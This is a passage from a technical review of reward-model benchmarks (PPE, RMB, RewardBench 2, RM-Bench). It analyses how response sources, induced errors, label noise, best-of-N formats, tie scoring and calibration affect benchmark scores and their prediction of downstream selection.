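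The 10% rule is partly meant to exclude answers that are right by luck, with nonsensical reasoning. It can't do this on GPQA, where each question has four options. A model that guesses at random will be right about 8 times in 32, which is within the permitted range. A reward model that gives a lucky answer a low score for its bad reasoning then loses credit for a sensible judgement. The best reward model in PPE's results, Athene-RM-70B, had 59% accuracy on GPQA and 77% on MMLU-Pro. GPQA's difficulty is probably the main reason for the gap, but lucky guesses may contribute.

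Using four models can also show whether the source of the responses affects the ranking of reward models. The next table uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B's responses | Gemma 2 9B's responses | Claude 3 Haiku's responses | GPT-4o mini's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
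| Athene-RM-70B | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.648 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.586 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.574 |

Athene-RM-70B ranks first on every model's responses, but the order below it changes a lot. On Llama's responses, Nemotron is second of the 14 reward models tested and OffsetBias is tenth. On Claude 3 Haiku's responses, the two swap places. Some of this may be due to the prompts, since the filter kept different ones for each model. Even so, a developer who picked the second-ranked reward model based on one model's responses could end up with a mediocre one for a different policy.

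RMB, by contrast, takes its responses from 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhou and colleagues gave priority to pairs whose responses came from two different models. They limited the gap in quality within a pair, which removes the most obvious mismatches. Still, most of these comparisons are unlike anything a reward model scores in PPO.

RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models plus some written by humans, and how it combines them varies by domain. In Precise IF, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise an item might pair a poor response that obeys the constraint with an excellent one that ignores it, and it isn't clear which should win. In the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared items whose responses came from a single source with items that mixed sources. The two kinds were about equally difficult, and reward models'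 scores on them correlated above 0.85. Mixing sources may therefore do less harm than expected in theory, at least when the task is to judge whether a text contains a false statement.

Neither design gives a developer strictly on-policy responses, and no fixed dataset can. PPE's responses are on-policy for four models from 2024, but a policy that started as one of those models would drift away from those responses during training. A developer can still reuse the procedure, which is to take prompts with an automatic checker, sample 32 answers per prompt from their own policy, and measure how well each candidate reward model separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Frick and colleagues present their method partly as a template for this kind of extension.

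### Natural and induced errors

Benchmark builders need wrong answers, and good models don't always make enough mistakes. Builders can instead instruct a model to make them, as in RM-Bench's chat pairs. Frick and colleagues reject this because it biases what errors look like and where they occur. They want "unforced" errors, which a model makes without being told to.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the way wrong answers are produced affects how hard a benchmark is for reward models. For the Factuality domain, they collected ordinary responses and others written under an instruction to include subtle factual errors. They then built versions of the domain whose wrong answers were all natural, all induced, or mixed. The all-natural version was the hardest for reward models. Induced errors seem to contain some cue that reward models detect, so a benchmark made of them overstates how well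 a reward model would recognize a policy's real mistakes.

They used a mixture anyway, because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts. The rest of the benchmark is mixed as well.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Prompts | Wrong responses | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural and induced | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise IF | 160 | Natural | Checking programs, plus a manual check |
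| Math | 183 | Natural | Majority answer, plus a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Natural and induced | GPT-4o with written criteria, plus a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Induced: answers to a slightly altered prompt | The construction itself |
| Ties | 102 | Written for the benchmark | Manual check |

The top reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 98.4 on Focus, where every wrong answer is induced, but 77.6 on Math and 66.3 on Precise IF, where every wrong answer is natural. The comparison is only suggestive because the domains test different skills, but it is consistent with the result from Factuality.

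Malik and colleagues also had to induce errors on the safety prompts, because most recent models already refuse the requests they should refuse. To get enough bad responses, they added weak and deliberately unsafe models to the pool and used simple jailbreaks on others.

### Reward models lean towards their own family's text

A reward model may give higher scores to responses from the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues tested this by comparing reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen on 977 prompts, each answered by eight models. They converted the scores for each prompt into ranks because reward models use different scales. Every reward model ranked the same eight responses to each prompt, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether Qwen's responses are better than Llama's.

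Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same data. Training data also affects the rankings, since reward models trained on Tülu's preference data, which includes responses from Tülu, ranked Tülu's text higher.

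If one family wrote all the right answers in a benchmark, its reward models would therefore have a small unearned advantage. If it wrote the wrong ones, they would have a handicap. This is the best argument for a broad pool of authors. Pairs with a single author, as in PPE's correctness set and most of RM-Bench, avoid the problem in another way, because a lean that raises both scores equally doesn't change their order. (Lineage has a much bigger effect in PPO than this slight lean would suggest.)

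### Deciding which response is right

PPE uses no language model as a judge, and half of it relies on votes from Chatbot Arena users. The paper reports that 6,120 people cast these 16,038 votes, but its appendix gives the same number of voters for the separate 12,190 votes in the downstream test, so one of the two figures may be an error. Either way, thousands of people voted, so no individual's taste can dominate.

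The other half relies on automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code. For maths, Frick and colleagues used a symbolic solver, so that 7/4 and 1¾ count as the same answer. These labels are consistent and easy to produce, but they cover only the final answer, so lucky guesses are marked correct, as happened on GPQA.

GPT-4 labels RMB's responses in two steps. For each prompt, it first lists up to five features that a good response should have, then scores each response from 1 to 5 by how many it has. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different scores and asked three students to judge a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4's labels agreed with the students' judgments 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness, though with so few pairs each figure could be off by six points or more. On a separate set where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 84.7% and 97.6%, compared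 with 76.0% and 85.6% for scoring in a single step, so listing the features first seems to help.

GPT-4o ranked first on the resulting leaderboard, perhaps because its judgments resemble GPT-4's. That similarity can't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on helpfulness.

For RewardBench 2, GPT-4o labeled the Factuality responses as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each item, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items where its choice disagreed with GPT-4o's labels. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the hardest items, because two models are likely to disagree on those.

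The labels are also less stable than the procedure suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the response labeled correct in every Factuality item that was kept. Yet when Malik and colleagues tested the same model as a judge on the finished benchmark, it scored only 73.3 on Factuality. The two prompts asked somewhat different questions, and if the model was rating responses one at a time, it got only partial credit for ties. Still, much of the agreement behind these labels disappears when the wording of the question changes.

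In Math, the reference answer is the one that most samples from several strong models agree on. Malik and colleagues used a small Llama model to check whether each response matched it. Real users' questions lead to rounding differences and odd units, which cause errors in automatic matching, so they also checked every item by hand. They checked every Safety item by hand too, but for Focus they checked only the method used to construct the items.

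### How wrong labels cap the score

A reward model can lose points by being right when the label is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which it picks the truly better response, and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the label errors have nothing to do with the reward model's own errors, its measured accuracy is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e.$$

The first term counts pairs where the reward model and the label are both right, and the second counts pairs where they agree because both are wrong. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A perfect reward model then scores only 75%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. The wrong labels lower these scores and also halve the gaps between them.

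In RMB, GPT-4 and the students agree 75.4% of the time, but 12 of the 19 models on the leaderboard exceed that figure in pairwise accuracy on helpfulness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 83.8%. The agreement rate is therefore not an upper limit on accuracy, and the disagreement between GPT-4 and the students can't consist entirely of random mistakes by GPT-4.

One reason is that the students make mistakes too. They agreed with each other in only 70% of helpfulness pairs. If each is right with probability $h$, independently of the others, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

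$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = 0.70,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.82$. If GPT-4's labels are right with probability $q$, their agreement with a single student is

$$qh + (1-q)(1-h) = 0.754,$$

and so $q \approx 0.90$. If the 75.4% instead refers to the majority view of the three students, the same reasoning gives about 0.81. On this rough estimate, the ceiling for a perfect reward model is somewhere between 81% and 90%, and the best models are already close to it or inside that range.

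The other reason is that a reward model may share the errors in the labels. If GPT-4 and a reward model both overrate long answers with headings, for example, the reward model gains points from the faulty labels. Such errors are worse for a benchmark than random ones because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. Random errors compress the scores but, given enough pairs, leave the order of the reward models intact. PPE's human votes are noisy, and no reward model or judge in the published results agrees with more than 69% of them, but there are so many votes that the sampling error on each accuracy figure is only about half a point. RewardBench 2's Precise IF domain has much cleaner labels but only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points.

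Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by giving more weight to pairs on which model votes agreed. Two models, each with about 70 billion parameters, voted ten times on every pair. Human annotators also agreed more often on the pairs with consistent votes (79% of the time, compared with 66% on the least certain pairs), but the weighted scores predicted best-of-N results no better than the unweighted ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting favoured pairs that large models find easy, which is the same risk as with the discarded Factuality items in RewardBench 2.

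### Human preference or correctness

The choice of labels depends on what a reward model should reward, which researchers dispute. Malik and colleagues argue for objective correctness, because preference labels make somebody's subjective taste a training target. Frick and colleagues include both kinds of label, and found that accuracy on human votes better predicted how users would later rate the trained policies. Most requests to a chatbot have no checkable answer, and if the aim is a policy that people like, their votes measure that more directly than maths problems do.

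The case against votes is that style easily sways voters. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, simply favours longer responses. It agrees with 61.3% of the votes on English prompts, slightly more than ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (60.9%) and well above Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (57.5%), but it gets 46% on the correctness pairs and only 31% on code. Votes can therefore give a respectable score to an absurd rule that does badly on checked answers. When Frick and colleagues corrected the policies' ratings for length and formatting, the votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness scores predicted them as well as before.

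Deciding which answers are correct also involves taste. To keep the Safety domain uncontroversial, Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which people disagree about what a model should do. Its labels are objective partly because of these exclusions. RMB instead ranks two harmless responses against each other and prefers, for example, a refusal with useful guidance to a bare one. This is closer to what developers want from a policy, but it makes the labels depend more on the judge's opinion.

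It is still unclear which labels are better, because each group tested its labels against a matching outcome. Frick and colleagues measured downstream quality by votes on Chatbot Arena, and labels based on Chatbot Arena votes predicted it best. Malik and colleagues measured it mostly with tests that have checkable answers. The sensible choice of labels depends on which of these outcomes a developer cares about.

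The choice would hardly matter if the same reward models did well on both kinds of label, but it is unclear whether they do. Across the 17 reward models from the PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 correlates at 0.95 with PPE's correctness set and at 0.89 with its human votes. Here too, much of the correlation comes from the three models trained on flipped labels. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.81 for correctness but only 0.46 for votes. The correlation for votes is not statistically significant with 14 models, and those models come from only three base models, so the true relationship could be much stronger or close to zero.

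## Choosing the best of several responses: formats and scoring rules

RewardBench and RM-Bench compare two responses at a time. PPE, RMB and RewardBench 2 also use larger sets of responses, which better match how developers use a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, only the top-scoring response matters, so one overrated bad response can spoil the result no matter how well the reward model ranks the others.

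### Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy

Suppose a test has ten prompts, each with one right response and three wrong ones. Pairing each right response with each wrong one for the same prompt gives 30 comparisons. Two reward models each get six comparisons wrong, so both have 80% pairwise accuracy. The first makes all its mistakes on two prompts, where it scores the right response below all three wrong ones. The second makes one mistake on each of six prompts. If each model's top-scored response is chosen for every prompt, the first model picks the right response for eight prompts and the second for four.

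If a reward model has 80% pairwise accuracy and each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, the model could pick the right response on anywhere from 40% to 80% of prompts. The share is 40% if no prompt has more than one mistake, and 80% if the mistakes are concentrated in prompts where the model scores all three wrong responses above the right one. If the mistakes are independent, it is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, or 51%. Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three cases. A best-of-many item measures how often the model picks the right response, because the model passes only if it scores that response above all the wrong ones.

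Mistakes are not independent in practice, and even a reward model that returns random numbers shows why. It passes 25% of items with four responses, since each response is equally likely to come out on top. Three coin flips would all land the right way only 12.5% of the time. The difference arises because the three comparisons share the right response's score. The right response beats the first wrong one half the time. When it does, its score is probably on the high side, so it beats the second with probability 2/3 and then the third with probability 3/4:

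$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Biases make the comparisons even less independent. If the right response is short and plain, a reward model that favours length may score it below all three wrong ones.

### RMB's lists

To build RMB's lists, Zhou and colleagues took a response that GPT-4 had scored above at least two others and made it the winner, with the others as losers. A reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser. With $M$ lists and $P_i$ losers in list $i$, its accuracy is

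$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g\left(y_i^{\text{winner}},\, y_{ij}^{\text{loser}}\right),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. RMB's overall score is the average of four figures, for pairs and lists on helpfulness and on harmlessness, so pairs still make up half of it.

| Model | Kind | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
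|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Generative | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Classifier | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B preference-mix RM | Classifier | 56.2 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Lists lower every score in the table, but by very different amounts. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth of 19 on pairs to twelfth on lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro is well ahead of the Tulu classifier on harmlessness pairs but behind it on lists. (Judging by its name, the Tulu classifier is the 13B mixture model that had the highest RewardBench score in Ivison and colleagues' PPO experiment. RMB ranks it 18th of 19.)

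Part of the explanation may be how generative models judge. A classifier gives each response one score, and all its comparisons follow from those scores. A generative judge in RMB compares two responses at a time, so it can make a separate mistake in each comparison. The published figures are consistent with this. If comparisons were independent, the pass rate on lists could be no higher than the square of pairwise accuracy, because every list has at least two losing responses. All eight classifiers on the leaderboard exceed that limit on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the weakest generative judges fall well below it. This is only a rough check, because the lists and the separate pairs may differ in difficulty.

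Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, provide a clearer case. Their baseline classifier gets 48.6% of RMB's helpfulness pairs right, which is no better than chance, yet it passes 33.1% of the lists. If the comparisons within a list were independent, it would pass at most 24%. Adding a small network that adjusts the classifier's scores raised accuracy on helpfulness pairs by 4.3 points, but raised the pass rate on lists by only 0.3 points. A developer who looked only at pairs would expect best-of-N to improve more than the list results suggest.

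Lists also amplify label errors. By the rough estimate in the previous section, 81% to 90% of GPT-4's helpfulness labels are right. If the label errors are independent, a perfect reward model would agree with both labels in a two-loser list only 66% to 81% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 70.5% may therefore be close to the highest score that good judgement alone can reach.

### PPE's curves up to 32 responses

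Frick and colleagues use PPE's sets of 32 responses to simulate best-of-N sampling at every size up to 32. For each size $K$, they draw random sets $S_K$ of $K$ responses, let the reward model $R$ pick one from each set, and record how often the pick is correct. With $g(s) = 1$ for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the height of the curve at $K$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} R(s)\right)\right].$$

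At $K = 1$ the set contains only one response, so the curve starts at the policy's own accuracy. With a good reward model the curve then rises, because larger sets are more likely to contain a correct response. But they are also more likely to contain a wrong response that the reward model overrates.

In an invented example, a prompt has 32 responses, 8 of them correct. One reward model ranks all 8 above the 24 wrong ones. A second does the same, except that it scores one wrong response above everything else. The second model picks correctly from a random set of $K$ responses only if the set contains a correct response and omits the overrated one. The set omits the overrated response with probability $1 - K/32$.

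| Responses in the set (K) | Correct picks, perfect reward model | Correct picks, one overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% |
| 8 | 93% | 70% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% |

The second curve peaks at about 71% for sets of seven and then falls to zero. The average reward of the picked response can only rise as the sets grow, so a falling curve means that higher reward no longer goes with higher true quality, which is over-optimisation.

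Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers. The maximum score is its highest point, here 71%, and it mostly ignores over-optimisation. The end score is the value at $K = 32$, here 0%. If the end score is well below the maximum, the reward model has over-optimised. The third number is the squared error against the best response in each set:

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32} \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\left(g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} R(s)\right) - \max_{s \in S_K} g(s)\right)^2\right].$$

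Since $g$ is always 0 or 1, the squared term is 1 when the set contains a correct response but the reward model picks an incorrect one, and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the gap between the two columns of the table, averaged over all 32 sizes.

They also report the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which covers the whole ranking rather than only the top. For a single prompt, it is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the reward model orders correctly. The second reward model always fails at best-of-32 because it ranks one wrong response above every correct one. But it ranks the other 23 wrong responses below every correct one, so its area is nearly perfect at 23/24, or 0.96.

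On MBPP-Plus, the Python benchmark, Frick and colleagues found similar over-optimisation in many of the real reward models they plotted. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores the correct program above the incorrect one in only 44% of pairs on that benchmark, which is worse than picking at random, so its curve should fall from the start.

Frick and colleagues chose 32 responses partly because picking the best of 32 moves the output about as far from the original policy, in KL divergence, as PPO does. The two methods are only partly alike, since PPO can also make rare responses common. PPE supplements the sets of 32 with pairs because language-model judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once.

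### RewardBench 2's six domains

In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, each prompt comes with four responses, only one of them correct, and a reward model passes if it scores that response highest.

| Domain | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spotting false statements | A comparison of Test and one-day cricket. One wrong response claims that Test teams play at least four innings each. |
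| Precise IF | Checking an exact instruction | Explain the root meaning of "politics" and end every sentence with an emoji. |
| Math | Finding the correct solution, from school level to college level | Classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The wrong responses call it obtuse. |
| Safety | Refusing or complying as appropriate | A request for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The right response refuses. |
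| Focus | Staying on the question asked | Give the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One wrong response covers the environmental effects. |
| Ties | Treating equally good answers alike | Name a colour of the rainbow. |

Malik and colleagues used four responses instead of two, partly to lower the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. This leaves more room between the scores of random guessing and the best reward models, and makes weak models in a hard domain easier to tell from chance.

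The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so small domains count as much as large ones. Ten more correct responses in Precise IF, which has 160 prompts, raise the overall score by about one point. Ten more in Focus, which has 495 prompts, raise it by about a third of a point. The best model in the paper scores 84.1 but would score 88.7 if every prompt counted equally, because its two weakest domains, Precise IF and Math, are also the two smallest of the five with one correct response per prompt. Developers who care about one skill would do better to look at that domain's score, though some domains have few prompts.

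### The Ties score

Many questions have several equally good answers, and a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer one of them. The Ties domain tests this with prompts that have many right and many wrong answers. Its score has two parts. The first is accuracy, which requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. The second requires the margin between right and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the right ones. "Margin" here probably means the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one.

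The following invented scores are for the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow".

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B | Reward model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Indigo (right) | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest right minus highest wrong | 2.1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Highest right minus lowest right | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
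| Accuracy | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Margin larger than spread | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An accuracy test would find no mistakes in reward model B. In PPO, however, a policy would gain 0.5 points of reward by switching from "pink" to "indigo" and 3.5 by switching from "indigo" to "red", so most of the training signal would push it to say "red" every time. Malik and colleagues designed the second part to detect this. It compares two gaps from the same reward model, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

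The domain score is a weighted combination of the two parts. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard's description on Hugging Face states the weights, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 80 reflects occasional errors or frequent favouritism among right answers. The accuracy part is also very strict. Some prompts have more than 20 answers, according to a copy of the software's documentation on ecosyste.ms. With 7 right answers and 13 wrong ones, for example, a model fails the prompt if it gets just one of the 91 comparisons wrong.

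### Rating and ranking by generative judges

General chat models such as Gemini don't return a reward score, so Malik and colleagues tested them in two ways. In ranking, the judge reads all four responses together and picks the best, while in rating it scores each response separately from 1 to 10. Rating produces many ties between responses.

The judge gets half a point if the right response ties for the top rating with one other response, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if it ties with all three. This equals the average score the judge would get by breaking ties at random. A judge that rates everything 8 out of 10 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

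The results table shows each judge's score from whichever method, ranking or rating, worked better. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a judge can do, but it gives generative models a second attempt that classifiers don't get. It also makes the scores less useful to someone planning a PPO run. PPO usually needs a separate number for each response, which rating provides, but a judge with a high ranking score may give the same rating to most of a policy's responses.

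In Ties, the software always uses ratings because the sets are too large for a judge to rank. Coarse ratings may even help, since a judge that gives every right answer a 9 and every wrong one a 3 passes both parts of the score. Language-model judges have the two highest Ties scores in the paper's table, 90.6 and 90.1, and also the lowest, 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Scores and the leaderboard

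The table below shows some of the 21 top models in the current version of the paper. An asterisk marks a language-model judge.

| Model | Precise IF | Math | Ties | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B* | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| PGRM | 50.6 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
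| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 57.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 73.1 |

Precise IF is the weakest domain for all 21 models, and only seven reach 50%. The paper's introduction reports that leading models score below 40% in Precise IF and below 70% in Math, but those figures are older than the table, where the best scores are 66.3% and 89.8%.

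Reward models with similar averages can have very different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Math score in the table, by more than four points, but the lowest Focus score, while the 2024 Skywork model is almost the reverse. Malik and colleagues found some causes of such differences by training 120 reward models. Skywork's preference data helped most with Focus and Safety, and Tülu's with Factuality. In Math, the underlying language model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6, ahead of the ones they built on 70B models. Training for two passes over the data instead of the usual one also helped in some cases.

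Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues present as a sign of difficulty. The change from one wrong response per item to three could produce a drop of that size by itself. One of their reward models scores 88.9 on RewardBench and 72.6 on RewardBench 2. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass $0.889^3$, or 70%, of equally difficult items with three wrong responses. Real mistakes cluster, so the format probably explains less of the drop than this, and harder material explains the rest. Still, a 20-point drop is weak evidence that the questions themselves are much harder.

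When RewardBench 2 launched in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash led the leaderboard, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). It is seventh in the paper's current table. That table includes PGRM, which was added around August 2025, according to the file history of the official leaderboard, *reward-bench*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A June 2026 copy of Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects published results, appears to put the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the version with 40M data, at 86.5, but this figure is second-hand. The general models in the paper's table date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how well the judges of 2026 would do.

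Ai2 has frozen the original RewardBench leaderboard. The leaderboard's Hugging Face page now carries a warning that many of the top models were trained on AI-generated data with unintentional contamination. This warning is more direct evidence of inflated scores than the correlations between the two versions.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

A best-of-many item only records which response came first, but the size of the score differences also carries information. If a reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores imply how likely each response is to be the best. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested whether these implied probabilities are accurate on RewardBench 2. They extended the formula to four responses with the Plackett-Luce model, in its usual form

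$$p_i = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

(The paper's appendix omits the exponentials from the formula, which would not give valid probabilities for negative scores.) For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first response a 61% chance of being the best. The reward model is well calibrated if about 61% of the responses given roughly that chance are right.

Thies and colleagues sorted all the predictions into ten bins by probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that were right. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

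$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{share right}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. They left out Ties, because its items have more than one right answer, and also left out two models whose training method doesn't produce scores of the required kind.

Well-calibrated reward models also tended to have high accuracy. Of the benchmark's scores, the overall leaderboard score was the most strongly related to calibration, though the relationship was far from perfect. Among the individual domains, the relationship was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise IF. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in Focus and Safety, whereas one small mistake can make a maths answer or a response to an exact instruction fail completely. Math and Precise IF also have the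 fewest prompts of the five domains tested, so noisier accuracy figures could weaken the relationship.

Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Tripling the scores in the example to 6, 3, 0 and 0 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the first response's implied chance from 61% to 95%. Best-of-N selection would still pick the same response. In PPO, tripling every score has the same effect on the objective as cutting the KL penalty's weight to a third, so the policy can move further from where it started. A developer can correct for this by adjusting the penalty, but no single adjustment helps if the reward model is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others. Thies and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether better calibration leads to better policies.

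## Do benchmark scores predict best-of-N selection?

Best-of-N selection is the easiest way to test whether a benchmark score predicts downstream performance, because it doesn't require training a policy. Researchers generate the policy's responses once, score the same set with every reward model, and compare the quality of each model's top-scored responses with its benchmark score. The papers on RewardBench 2, RMB and RM-Bench all report such a test. PPE includes simulated best-of-N selection in the benchmark itself, with 81,760 graded responses according to Frick, Li and colleagues in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

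| Benchmark | Policy | Responses per prompt | Reward models | Outside tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 16 | 113 | GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, BIG-Bench Hard, PopQA, HumanEval+ | Pearson correlation of 0.87 |
| RMB | Several, including five with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 5 | Classifiers only | MixEval, MixEval-Hard, Arena-Hard, AdvBench | Positive rank correlations |
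| RM-Bench | Tulu 2 13B | – | – | HumanEval, MATH | A rising trend |

### The correlation of 0.87

The RewardBench 2 test is by far the largest. Malik and colleagues used an early version of Tulu 3 that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations. For very large evaluations, they used only a sample of the prompts. The average score of the responses each reward model selected correlated at 0.87 with that reward model's overall RewardBench 2 score.

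A correlation is easier to judge as a rate of correct choices. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reward models also picks better responses is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

For $r = 0.87$ this is 84%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the benchmark helps a lot, but about one comparison in six would still be wrong.

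Among the six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the downstream average. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging because spotting false statements is useful in many tasks. Math scores predicted results especially well on the two maths tests and on HumanEval+, which tests Python programming. Focus and Ties correlated more weakly, probably because none of the seven evaluations measures those skills. None of them measures safety either, so the 0.87 correlation is no evidence that a reward model will pick safe responses.

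Two of the evaluations, IFEval and PopQA (a test of factual recall), were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks rather than the benchmark, because both also correlated less with the other downstream tests. The weaker prediction still matters to a developer who mainly cares about one of those tasks.

### Lists and pairs in RMB

Zhou and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ reward models without ties is

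$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its rank downstream. They ran best-of-5 selection in two ways, with all five responses from one policy or with one response from each of five policies. MixEval combines 18 tasks with known answers and has a harder version, Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests, and AdvBench tests safety against adversarial prompts.

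RMB's rankings correlated positively with the best-of-N results, while the original RewardBench's correlated poorly. RMB's correlations were modest, though. Zhou and colleagues present them in charts, and the summary chart's axis stops at 0.6. They also left out generative judges because the many comparisons would have required too much AI feedback, and RMB's leaderboard has only eight classifiers. With eight reward models, $\rho$ has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. In so small a group, one misranked model can lower $\rho$ sharply. If the benchmark's top model came last downstream and the other seven kept their order, $\rho$ would fall from 1 to 0.33.

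Zhou and colleagues also found that lists generally predicted the results better than pairs, which would support the best-of-many format. But in the published scores, the two formats rank the eight classifiers almost identically, which leaves little room for such a difference. On both helpfulness and harmlessness, only third and fourth place swap. On helpfulness, those places belong to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward, which are 0.1 points apart in both formats. Swapping two neighbours among eight can change $\rho$ by at most 0.17, so if the test used these eight classifiers, the advantage of lists depends on the order of classifiers with nearly equal scores. The formats differ much more for generative judges, which were not in the test.

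### Why some agreement is expected

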